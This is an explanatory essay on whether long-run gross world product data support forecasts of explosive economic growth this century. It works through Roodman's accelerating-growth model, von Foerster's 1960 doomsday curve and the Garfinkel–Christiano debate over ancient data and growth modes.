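# Forecasting explosive economic growth from long-run history: does the conclusion survive a change of extrapolation?

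## The forecast, and the claim that it survives a change of curve

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts it at about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. Several researchers have fitted curves to estimates of GWP going back to the beginnings of farming, and some of those curves, when extended, reach infinity before 2100. Some forecasters take this as a sign that growth could become enormously faster within the century, though nobody expects infinite output. Critics think such curves fit the past too badly to support that conclusion. Holden Karnofsky, who relied on the forecast in a series of essays about the coming century, has argued that its conclusion would probably hold even if the critics were right about the curve.

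### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double if that rate holds, which for a growth rate g is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g). Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% a year and in 2.6 years at 30%. After ten years, the world economy would be about a third larger at 3% growth and almost fourteen times its starting size at 30%.

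*Explosive growth* means GWP growth above 30% a year, the threshold used in Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Present growth is roughly a tenth of that. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

An economy with a constant growth rate grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In an accelerating-growth model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose two economies each start at a size of 100 and take 70 years to double for the first time, which is growth of about 1% a year. The first economy keeps growing at that rate, while in the second each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

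| Year | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 200 | 200 |
| 105 | 283 | 400 |
| 122.5 | 336 | 800 |
| 131.3 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 135.6 | 383 | 3,200 |
| 140 | 400 | no finite value |

The waits of 70, 35, 17.5 years and so on add up to 140 years, so the second economy passes every finite size before year 140. Mathematicians call this kind of curve hyperbolic. The infinity is an artefact, since no real economy could become infinite, but explosive growth comes before it. The doubling that begins in year 135.6 takes only 2.2 years.

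How sharply growth speeds up depends on an exponent, the scale effect (B), which links the growth rate to the level of output. If B is 0, growth is steady and exponential. In the table B is 1, because the growth rate doubles whenever output does. If B were 0.5, each doubling would take about 71% as long as the previous one, and the same economy's output would become infinite around year 239. Any B above 0 leads to infinite output by some finite date, and a smaller B makes that date later.

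The usual explanation for such behaviour is a feedback loop through ideas. More output supports more people, more people have more ideas, and everybody can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough. Roodman illustrates the loop with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains four units instead of one, rising from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. All four inputs are accumulable, meaning that their quantity rises when output rises. If technology stood still, or grew at a fixed rate regardless of output, growth would not accelerate in this way.

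### The record, roughly

By Davidson's reading of the figures Roodman assembled, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. Extrapolating that pattern gives 30% growth within a few decades.

The dates are loose. Roodman's series itself appears in the technical companion to the 2020 essay, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, and the averages between its entries already exceed 0.3% in the eleventh century, fall back for three hundred years, and reach 3% only after 1950. Averages over longer stretches of the same series look like this:

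| Period | GWP at start and end (billion 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.005% | about 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 2.0 to 78 | 0.07% | about 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 78 to 120 | 0.04% | about 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 120 to 274 | 0.17% | about 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 274 to 741 | 0.31% | about 220 years |
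| 1820–1913 | 741 to 2,767 | 1.4% | about 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | about 39 years |
| 1950–2019 | 5,318 to 73,640 | 3.9% | about 18 years |

Nobody measured output for most of this span. The first entry, for instance, is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a conventional figure for bare subsistence. Much of the dispute over the curve is about how far to trust such numbers.

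Over the past 150 years, by contrast, income per person in the leading economies, usually represented by the United States, has grown at about 2% a year with no sign of speeding up. Davidson explains both the earlier acceleration and this steady growth by the demographic transition, a change beginning in the late nineteenth century after which higher income brought fewer children instead of more. Until then, extra output had led to more people and so to more ideas. Once extra output no longer increased the population, growth in income per person settled at a roughly constant pace.

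A forecaster can therefore extend either of two trends, and the growth rates they imply for the end of the century differ by a factor of ten. Davidson would put some weight on both, with more on the recent steady trend for the next few decades, because its data are newer and better, and progressively more on the long accelerating trend for distant dates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* is similarly inconclusive. It finds that past growth rates range over five orders of magnitude, so a constant rate describes history poorly, but also that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend.

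### Forecasting from the outside

Extending a ten-thousand-year trend means taking what psychologists call the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases and leaves out the particulars of the present one. A family planning to renovate its kitchen takes an inside view when it adds up the time for each job, and an outside view when it asks how long its neighbours' renovations took. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that adding outside views to inside ones makes predictions more accurate, and Roodman followed their advice in forecasting the world economy.

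The inside view is that population growth will probably slow or stop by 2100, and poorer countries will grow less quickly as they catch up with richer ones, so world growth should drift down to 2.5% a year or less. Roodman's outside view is based only on how growth has tended to change as the economy became larger. The accelerating-growth model he fitted to that history gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He thinks the tension between the two views is informative, but he does not propose that forecasters let the outside view overrule everything else they know.

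The method is awkward to apply here because the neighbours have many kitchens, but there is only one world economy. The similar cases have to be earlier stretches of its own history. Which stretches count as similar, and in what respect, depends on the curve the forecaster draws through them, which is why it matters so much whether a different curve changes the forecast.

### Karnofsky's conditional claim

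Ben Garfinkel challenged the curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel reviewed several datasets on premodern growth and found very little support for the claim that growth had been accelerating in step with the size of the economy since the start of farming. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel concluded that a one-off change explains this at least as well as long-run acceleration does, so there is less reason to expect a future explosion.

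Karnofsky replied in July 2021 with *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. At the time he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation that published both Roodman's work and Davidson's and has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. The reply is short, and more hedged than readers may remember.

Karnofsky's best guess is that accelerating growth fits the past reasonably well, though ambiguously, and he is far from confident of it. He then supposes that he is wrong, and that better data "decisively undermine this fit". This supposition goes further than Garfinkel did, whose overall verdict was that we are in a state of significant ignorance about premodern growth. Karnofsky accepts that such data would remove the basis for Roodman's projection, and that forecasters would need a replacement extrapolation, the projection they adopt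 after giving up the accelerating-growth model. He guesses that a good one "would still show a good chance of explosive (even 'infinite') growth this century".

Karnofsky's reason is that the main rival account of history also contains large accelerations. It divides the past into growth modes, long periods each with its own typical growth rate: a very slow one before agriculture, a somewhat faster one from about ten thousand years ago, and the modern one, which is about two hundred years old. Karnofsky takes it as undisputed that the modern period is much shorter than the others and has dramatically faster growth. If this speed-up was the arrival of a new mode rather than the latest part of a continuous acceleration, it raises the question of whether there could be another transition, to an even faster mode. The main attempt he knows of to answer that question is a 2000 paper by the economist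 Robin Hanson, which extrapolates from earlier transitions to a possible new mode, within about a century, in which output doubles every two weeks or less. Karnofsky finds this "qualitatively pretty similar" to the forecast from the accelerating curve.

He concedes that there are no very strong reasons to think growth modes follow any particular pattern, either in when they arrive or in how fast they are. Hanson's figures are a best guess at what to expect *if* the sequence is fairly regular, and extending that sequence is less straightforward than extending a single fitted curve. He also grants that his wider case would be "some amount weaker" without the accelerating fit.

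That wider case also rests on economic theory, which the condition doesn't affect. Many standard economic models imply explosive growth if machines take over both production and research, regardless of what happened in 5000 BCE. Karnofsky treated the historical fit as extra evidence that explosive growth is plausible, so without it the theoretical argument remains but has less support. He also allows that perfect information might reveal a mixture, with some periods of real acceleration and others that look more like distinct modes.

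### What "a good chance" leaves open

Karnofsky's sentence conflates three questions: whether explosive growth is possible, how probable it is by 2100, and how much that probability changes when the forecaster uses a different curve. Answering one does not settle the others.

The claim that explosive growth is possible needs the least support from history. If world growth has jumped before, a forecaster cannot dismiss another jump merely because growth has been steady for as long as anyone remembers. That is nearly enough for one of Karnofsky's purposes. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, published a month after the Cold Takes note, he addressed the objection that predictions of world-changing AI break so sharply with normal growth that they need extraordinary proof. He used the long record to lower that burden, and presented Roodman's projection as a perspective on how much proof to demand,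 explicitly not as his main forecast. Either account of the past supports this argument, though in the note he thinks the case would be a bit weaker if it rested on growth modes alone. But a faster growth mode need not be explosive. If output came to double every ten years, growth would be about 7% a year, which is more than twice today's rate but less than a quarter of the 30% threshold.

Estimating the probability of explosive growth by 2100 requires much more. On the growth-modes account, it requires estimating how likely the next transition is to begin in time and how fast the economy would then grow. The concession that modes may follow no pattern affects both estimates. The note gives no number, and "a good chance" could mean 10% to one reader and 60% to another. Karnofsky's estimate that transformative AI has about a two-thirds chance of arriving this century can't fill the gap, because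 it draws on evidence about AI as well as economic history, and it concerns the arrival of a technology rather than GWP growing by more than 30% in a year.

The effect of changing the curve is the difference between two probabilities, which "still a good chance" does not specify. A forecaster who gives explosive growth 90% on the accelerating curve and 45% on the replacement still gives it a good chance, even though the probability has halved. If another forecaster goes from 12% to 10%, the forecast has barely changed, but it was never high. Karnofsky's phrase "some amount weaker" describes the strength of his arguments, and he does not translate it into percentage points.

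The comparison must also use the same event and deadline for each curve. Karnofsky notes that, on Hanson's slower projections, the economy might not run into fundamental limits until some way into the twenty-second century. If the economy began doubling every two years in 2090, it would be growing at about 41% a year and would count as explosive by 2100, though it would still be far from the infinity on the original curve.

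## Fitting the accelerating-growth curve and reading off its forecast

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted an accelerating-growth curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The curve reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. When the paper came out, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite.

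Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete for food. But people can communicate and cooperate, so the three researchers supposed that a larger human population would improve its own living conditions and grow faster. The table compares their formula with the population series that Roodman later assembled.

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Roodman's series (billions) |
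|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 |

Population stayed ahead of the curve for more than thirty years. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups to the paper includes a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". After 1993 the two columns separate quickly. The curve implied that population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026). But population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fallen by half, as Roodman noted in the essay for Open Philanthropy. A month before the forecast date of November 13, 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would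 end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

The 1960 paper checked its own reliability by estimating how accurately earlier people could have predicted the date from the evidence of their day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the error was down to about ten years. But these figures measured only how closely the data had followed the curve up to that point, so they could not show that families were about to become smaller. The margins of error on the later GWP forecasts have the same limitation.

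### The equation and its explosion date

Von Foerster's equation works equally well for output. Let y be GWP and let t be time in years. Then

growth rate = s × y^B

where B is the scale effect and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. To see why output reaches infinity, consider the quantity x = y^(−B), which gets smaller as output gets larger. If y follows the equation, x falls by exactly s × B every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a date one can work out in advance, and when x is zero, y is infinite. Starting from output y₀, the wait is y₀^(−B) ÷ (s × B) years. If T is the date on which the wait ends, output at any earlier time is

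y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

Putting this back into the first equation gives the most useful result for a forecaster:

growth rate = 1 ÷ (B × years left)

The constant s has dropped out. Anyone who knows B and the explosion date knows the growth rate that the curve assigns to every year in history. With Roodman's estimates, B = 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, the curve gives these rates:

| Years left | Date | Growth rate on the curve |
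|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1047 | 0.18% |
| 100 | 1947 | 1.8% |
| 28 | 2019 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 2037 | 18% |
| 6.1 | late 2040 | 30% |
| 1 | 2046 | 182% |

These are rates at a single instant. Output that grows by 30% over a full year is growing at an instantaneous rate of about 26%, which the curve reaches 6.9 years before the end. By either measure, growth becomes explosive six or seven years before output becomes infinite. The projected levels of output are hard to take seriously as a description of an economy. By Roodman's calculation, the line passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

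The entry for 2019 deserves attention, because it is checkable. Roodman's own series has GWP growing by 2.9% that year, less than half of what the curve gives. The mismatch is possible because the equation works out growth from the size of the economy and ignores how fast the economy has been growing lately. (Davidson later re-based the model on the current growth rate, which postpones the explosion considerably.)

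### Adding chance

A smooth curve gives a date but no probabilities, and history has not been smooth. When growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague or war that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, which leaves it smaller than it would have been and slows growth further. The simplest way to add probabilities, which is to fit the best curve and treat each point's distance from it as an independent error, therefore doesn't work.

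The number of years left before the explosion is proportional to y^(−B), where y is output. With B at 0.55, losing 10% of output lengthens the wait by 6%, which is a delay of 1.7 years if the explosion was 28 years away and 60 years if it was a thousand years away. An early accident can therefore shift all of later history, and a forecaster who ignores such accidents will be too confident about the date.

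The economist Michael Kremer had come closer in 1993, by predicting population growth over each interval from the population at its start and adding an independent error. Roodman objects that this method is inconsistent when the intervals differ in length. If the rule holds for every five-year step, then applying it twice, so that the random error in the first step affects growth in the second, gives a different distribution of outcomes after ten years than Kremer's method gives for a single ten-year interval. The inconsistency is serious in a series where some entries are 5,000 years apart and others nine.

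Roodman's solution was to let chance act continuously. In each instant, output changes for three reasons:

- Reinvestment adds s × y^(1+B), which is the accelerating part.
- Depreciation, the wearing-out of what people have built or learned, removes a fixed proportion δ of output.
- A random shock pushes output up or down, with a typical size set by a constant σ multiplied by y^(1+B/2).

Because the time steps are infinitely short, the same rule applies over a decade or a millennium. Every shock changes the level of output, and the new level determines the growth that follows.

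The odd exponent on the shock is there for convenience. It means that x = y^(−B), which fell in a straight line before, now moves randomly towards or away from zero, following a process that the mathematician William Feller worked out in 1951 and that finance has used since the 1980s. Exact formulas give the probability distribution of x after any length of time, and an explosion occurs when x reaches zero. The drawback, as Roodman acknowledges, is that B has to govern both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, so the model may overstate or understate how random history has been.

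Fitting the model means finding the values of the four constants (s, B, δ and σ) that make the recorded history most probable. For each set of trial values, a computer starts from the output recorded for 10,000 BCE, uses the formulas to calculate a probability density for output in 5000 BCE, and evaluates that density at the recorded figure. It then does the same for 4000 BCE, starting from the recorded figure for 5000 BCE, and continues in this way to 2019. The product of these densities is the likelihood of the trial values. The computer tries other values until it can't raise the likelihood any further.

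Roodman tested the method on simulated histories in which the true B was 0.552. The estimates were almost unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. So the method recovers B well from a series of this length if the world follows the equation, but this test can't show whether it does, because the simulated histories were generated from the equation.

### The estimates

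The preferred series has 36 entries from 10,000 BCE to 2019, 26 of them before 1900. Each entry is population multiplied by income per person. The population figures before 1500 come from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most of the later ones from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison also estimated income per person for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 on. For the dates in between, and back to the subsistence figure for 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. The fit gives the oldest entries about a third as much weight as the newest because they are so uncertain.

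The estimated scale effect is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about three and a half times larger. A statistical test firmly rejects steady exponential growth, meaning a single typical growth rate for all twelve thousand years. The test did not compare the curve with a sequence of growth modes.

Starting from output in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range measures how precisely the data determine the median, not the spread of possible outcomes. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity possible but avoidable. It is still almost unavoidable, because the estimates imply that depreciation outweighs reinvestment only in an economy producing less than about $70 million a year, and output in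 2019 was roughly a million times that. Under this equation, a run of bad luck long enough to shrink output that far is almost inconceivable. But the 1 in 10^69 figure assumes that the equation and its fitted constants are right, and the chance that the equation is wrong is far greater.

The model allows very different histories when it starts from 10,000 BCE. Roodman plotted twenty, of which one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have still not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output lies mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulations. The fit is good, but Roodman chose the constants using the same data. When he fitted the model only to the data before each point, actual output was surprisingly high in 1820 and surprisingly low in recent decades.

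Davidson used the model to forecast when growth will first exceed 30% in a year. The median is 2043, and the 80% range runs from 2034 to 2065. The range extends 9 years before the median and 22 years after it because bad luck can delay an acceleration by more than good luck can hasten it. There is a 10% chance that explosive growth starts after 2065 or not at all, so the accelerating-growth model, taken at face value, gives more than a 90% probability of explosive growth by 2100.

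Roodman's paper is dated June 2020. He posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but its estimates still use no data after 2019.

### How far the answer moves with different data

Roodman re-estimated the model on other versions of the record. In the table, "ten-yearly" means he used one observation per decade after 1950, plus 2019. Standard errors are in brackets where he reports them.

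| Data | Scale effect (B) | Median explosion |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) |
| Preferred series, old figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
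| Preferred series, old figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's GWP series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48 years) |
| GWP per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5 years) |
| Income per person in France | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43 years) |

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the forecast, at least if they all run in the same direction. Roodman scaled each entry down according to its uncertainty, so that the oldest fell to about 37% of their original value and the newest hardly changed. This moved the median forecast date by three years, and scaling the entries up instead moved it by four.

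The treatment of the years since 1950 makes a much larger difference. Using every annual figure instead of one every ten years delays the predicted explosion by 26 years, to 2073. Roodman suspects that the annual data bias B downwards, because a boom that lifts output above its trend is usually followed by slower growth, which counts in the model as evidence that a larger economy grows more slowly. This is a reasonable argument for the ten-yearly data, but Roodman describes his preference for them as mild. The margin of error on the 2073 date extends just past 2100.

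Extending the series back to a million BCE has little effect on the forecast date. But when the longer series includes annual data after 1950, the fitted model gives early humans a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests that takeoff may have been improbable, and we are here to notice it only because it happened, or that the model may be badly incomplete. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE partly because language, which appeared some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, probably changed how ideas spread, so a single set of constants may not describe growth both before and after it.

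A more troubling problem is that the forecast depends on when the series ends. A forecaster using Roodman's method and data in 2000 would have put the explosion in 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data delays it by sixteen years, to 2047. With De Long's figures, which estimate ancient incomes differently, the forecast made in 2000 would have been 2022, a year that passed without an explosion.

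The scale effect for population is nearly the same as for GWP, and about half what Kremer found and von Foerster's curve implied. But the median explosion date for population is 2175, presumably because fertility has fallen. So the forecast of an explosion this century depends on measuring the human economy by its output. Roodman chooses output because it can be reinvested in all the sources of growth, whereas producing more people requires more than people.

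The model fits the series for income per person less well. Incomes were nearly flat for millennia and then rose abruptly, so the estimated acceleration is steeper. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the model's median path for France explodes before 6600 BCE. France was meant to stand in for the technological frontier, but because the model does not describe its history, the French date of 2065 adds little support to the 2047 forecast, even though the two dates look compatible.

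The median stays between 2041 and 2073 across the versions that use GWP up to 2019, which is decent evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on one dubious number from antiquity. But all of these checks use the same equation, so they don't test whether a different kind of curve would give a similar forecast.

### Instability, not a date

Roodman names three things the equation leaves out that would matter increasingly as growth sped up. Investment and invention take time, but in the equation each gain feeds back instantly. People would also change how much they save and invest as their circumstances changed. And the Earth receives only a limited flow of usable energy.

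The first omission alone might not change much. Output would stop short of infinity but could still become enormous, and Roodman thinks the most plausible cause would be artificial intelligence. The limits of nature could turn growth into collapse. In one simulation, he gave the economy a stock of natural resources that renews itself slowly and that production depletes. The economy accelerates as before for a long time. As the explosion approaches, production uses up the resources faster than they recover, and the same feedback that drove growth sends output plunging to zero.

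Roodman therefore reads the infinity as a sign that the human project is "intrinsically unstable". He relies on theory as well as the fitted curve. In a standard growth model where every input can accumulate, growth stays constant only if the parameters happen to balance exactly. Otherwise it speeds up without limit or dies away. Textbook models get steady growth by assuming that some input, usually technology, improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman thus finds the long acceleration easier to explain than the steadiness of the past two centuries. He considers population growth the most natural source of that steadiness, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept rising at much the same pace.

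This claim is weaker than the forecast and easier to defend, but a model with one variable cannot represent the demographic transition. If the transition broke the old feedback, as Davidson thinks, the instability would return only if something else restored that feedback.

Von Foerster had treated his infinity similarly. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some form of control to limit the population. The 1960 paper called this missing control a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for the number of people, and suggested that holding the population steady would mean cutting the average family to just over two children.

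## Finding out what has failed: the old data, the shape of the curve or the recent decades

Karnofsky supposed that better data might undermine the accelerating fit, but did not say which part of it would fail. Critics have made three separate complaints. The figures for ancient output may be too poor to show any pattern. Growth may have risen in a few steps, which a smooth curve only appears to fit. Or the curve may have described the world well until the twentieth century and then stopped applying. A forecaster who distrusts only the ancient figures can keep the curve and fit it to later ones, but this doesn't help if the curve itself stopped working around 1960. Karnofsky moved straight to growth modes, which are the natural replacement if growth rose in steps, but a less obvious one if the data are bad or the curve stopped applying recently.

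### Output before 1500

Historians base their estimates of early populations on ancient censuses, where there were any, and on how many people a given kind of farming could feed on an area of land. Published totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. But Roodman warns that they are not independent, because later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures.

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a supplement to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, traces some of the borrowing between datasets. Kremer (1993) relied on the McEvedy and Jones atlas, as Roodman later did. Maddison made some estimates of his own, but he used the atlas to fill gaps and drew on it heavily for every date before 1500. Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a decades-old book.

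Estimates of income per person are no more reliable. De Long extended the income figures backwards by assuming that income and population growth had always been related as they were between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. He estimated that average income rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly, from $467 to $453.

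Newer reconstructions have not helped much. HYDE, a database for climate modelling, combines the older population estimates and fills in the dates between them, and Roodman saw no sign that it adds new information. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has revised incomes in Western Europe, but the revisions Roodman used include no new world totals. HYDE publishes margins of error (25% either way in 1700, 75% in year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE), but its compilers do not say how confident they are in them.

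An error of 75% in the output estimate for year 1 would be enough to explain the apparent acceleration in growth before 1500. In Roodman's series, output grows by an average of 0.039% a year from 10,000 BCE to year 1, and by 0.084% a year from then to 1500, so the growth rate seems to have doubled. If output in year 1 was 75% higher than estimated, the two averages become 0.044% and 0.046%, which are nearly equal.

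Garfinkel tested for acceleration by fitting the accelerating-growth equation to population figures up to 1700. The estimated exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the figures are compatible with steady growth, but its upper end is just below the 0.56 that Roodman estimated for population from the whole record. The range clearly excludes Kremer's value of 1. Garfinkel assumed ordinary independent errors instead of using Roodman's more careful treatment of chance, and he gives the result little weight either way because he doesn't trust the underlying numbers.

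The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the discussion below Garfinkel's post. If population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied by 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, in that earlier period. Roodman's series has roughly 170 million people in year 1, so only about 13,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BCE. The usual estimate is 4 million. The early figures are unreliable, but nobody thinks they are wrong by a factor of 300, so growth after year 0 must have been faster than the earlier average.

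This argument is weak because, as Christiano says, it also needs a good figure for year 0. It also includes the years from 1500 to 1700, when the industrial speed-up had already begun on the rival account. If population only doubled between year 0 and 1500, the same rate implies about a hundredfold increase over the previous 10,000 years, which is much easier to believe. Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures for those fifteen centuries are too noisy to use. He thinks discarding them removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but also one of the main pieces against it, since growth in that period was slower than the curve would suggest.

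Garfinkel put more trust in archaeology. Archaeologists can count the radiocarbon-dated remains from each period in a region and treat the count as a rough measure of population, on the assumption that more people leave more behind. The studies Garfinkel collected often show isolated surges of growth, in different regions and at different times. Researchers typically linked each surge to the start of intensive farming in that region. If they are right, the smooth global curve may be an average of many local jumps.

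Christiano doubted that such counts can track population while people are changing how they live and what they make. He also noticed that most of these regions already had some farming before the surge, so the authors may have dated "intensive" farming to whenever growth picked up. Two exponential curves joined at a convenient date will fit almost any noisy series fairly well, even if the underlying process is continuous. Garfinkel was unsure whether the authors had defined intensive farming independently of the growth it was supposed to explain. He thought the other ancient datasets are probably more or less useless for settling the dispute, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are too.

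So the ancient record gives little support to either side. A forecaster needs to know how much the projection depended on that record, and Davidson tested this by refitting Roodman's model to shorter and shorter stretches of history.

| First year of data | Median date of explosive growth |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 |
| 2000 BCE | 2046 |
| 1 CE | 2051 |
| 1000 | 2091 |
| 1300 | 2098 |
| 1600 | 2171 |
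| 1800 | 2213 |

Leaving out everything before year 1 delays the forecast date by only eight years. Leaving out everything before 1000 delays it by nearly half a century, to 2091, and lowers the probability of explosive growth by 2100 from more than 90% to a little over one half. The dates in the last three rows could easily move by decades, because the model fits those short series badly. Still, a forecaster who drops the ancient data and keeps the curve gets a much lower probability, though many people would call it "a good chance".

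### Steps or a smooth curve

Rejecting one accelerating curve does not rule out the others. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested Kremer's special case, in which B is 1, whereas growth accelerates with any B above 0.

The difference matters a lot when the data are noisy. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, output in Roodman's series rose about 170-fold. The growth rate should also have risen 170-fold if B were 1, about 17-fold if B were 0.55, and less than threefold if B were 0.2. Even poor data can rule out a 170-fold rise, but they may not be enough to distinguish a threefold rise from none. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had begun by testing B = 1 and only partly revised the document, and his reading of the radiocarbon graphs still compares B = 1 with steady growth.

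The two men also had different uses for the curve. Garfinkel was mainly interested in Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, which requires growth to have been rising long beforehand, so he cared almost entirely about the evidence before 1700. Someone extending a trend into the future has no reason to discard the later data.

Better evidence against a smooth curve comes from Roodman's own model. When he fitted it to the record up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820. One such result would mean little, but the entries for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and the four from 1990 to 2019 were all below the 30th. Because the model treats the shocks in each period as independent, any three given entries in a row have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of all landing above the 90th percentile,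 though this overstates the case somewhat because nobody picked these three in advance. Some centuries seem to be better for growth than others, which the model cannot represent.

Davidson also fitted the model separately to the periods before and after the Industrial Revolution.

| Data | Scale effect (B) | Median date of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–2020 | 0.55 | 2043 |
| 10,000 BCE–1600 | 0.18 | 2951 |
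| 1800–2020 | 0.03 | 2213 |

This is roughly the pattern a step would produce. Growth on each side is closer to steady, and much of the acceleration in the full series comes from the jump between them. But the estimate of 0.18 has a standard error of only 0.02, so within this model steady growth fits the data before 1600 poorly, contrary to what Garfinkel found for population. The estimate also depends heavily on one entry. When Davidson dropped that entry by starting the series in 5000 BCE, B rose from 0.18 to 0.50, so I would not rest either account of history on this estimate.

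On the step-change account, growth was slow and steady until about 1500, rose over the next four centuries, and has been steady at a faster rate since about 1900. A step that takes four hundred years is hard to tell from a curve, and Davidson thinks the output data are consistent with either, so the case for a step depends largely on what historians say about the period. Before 1500, most people farmed, muscles and plants supplied most of the energy, goods and news travelled no faster than wind or animals could carry them, and organised research hardly existed. Garfinkel finds it easy to believe that such an economy had a lower maximum growth rate.

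Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account as an example of how the change could have reinforced itself. Expanding trade raised wages in England, which made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, and coal was cheap enough to run them profitably. Growth that had depended on trade could then continue through invention. He also says that potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the population surge after 1500. If so, part of the apparent acceleration came from a gain that could not be repeated.

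Christiano was unpersuaded. He argued that growth rose throughout the centuries after 1500, the only ones with tolerable data, and that a few exponential curves joined together fit those centuries terribly. Such a model also has more parameters, so it should fit better than a single curve even if it is wrong. And the more things that changed, the more the model must account for why they changed together, because many separate changes at scattered dates would add up to a smooth acceleration. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason, and that nobody should expect a messy worldwide transition to follow a neat curve. He concluded that the two accounts were at least comparably plausible.

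His own favourite alternative is less tidy than a series of steps. He suspects that growth within each era was irregular but stayed under a rough ceiling, which rose from one era to the next. This may well be closer to the truth, but it gives a forecaster very little to extrapolate. Roodman is open to growth accelerating in episodes, and puts significant weight on all of those episodes being in the past.

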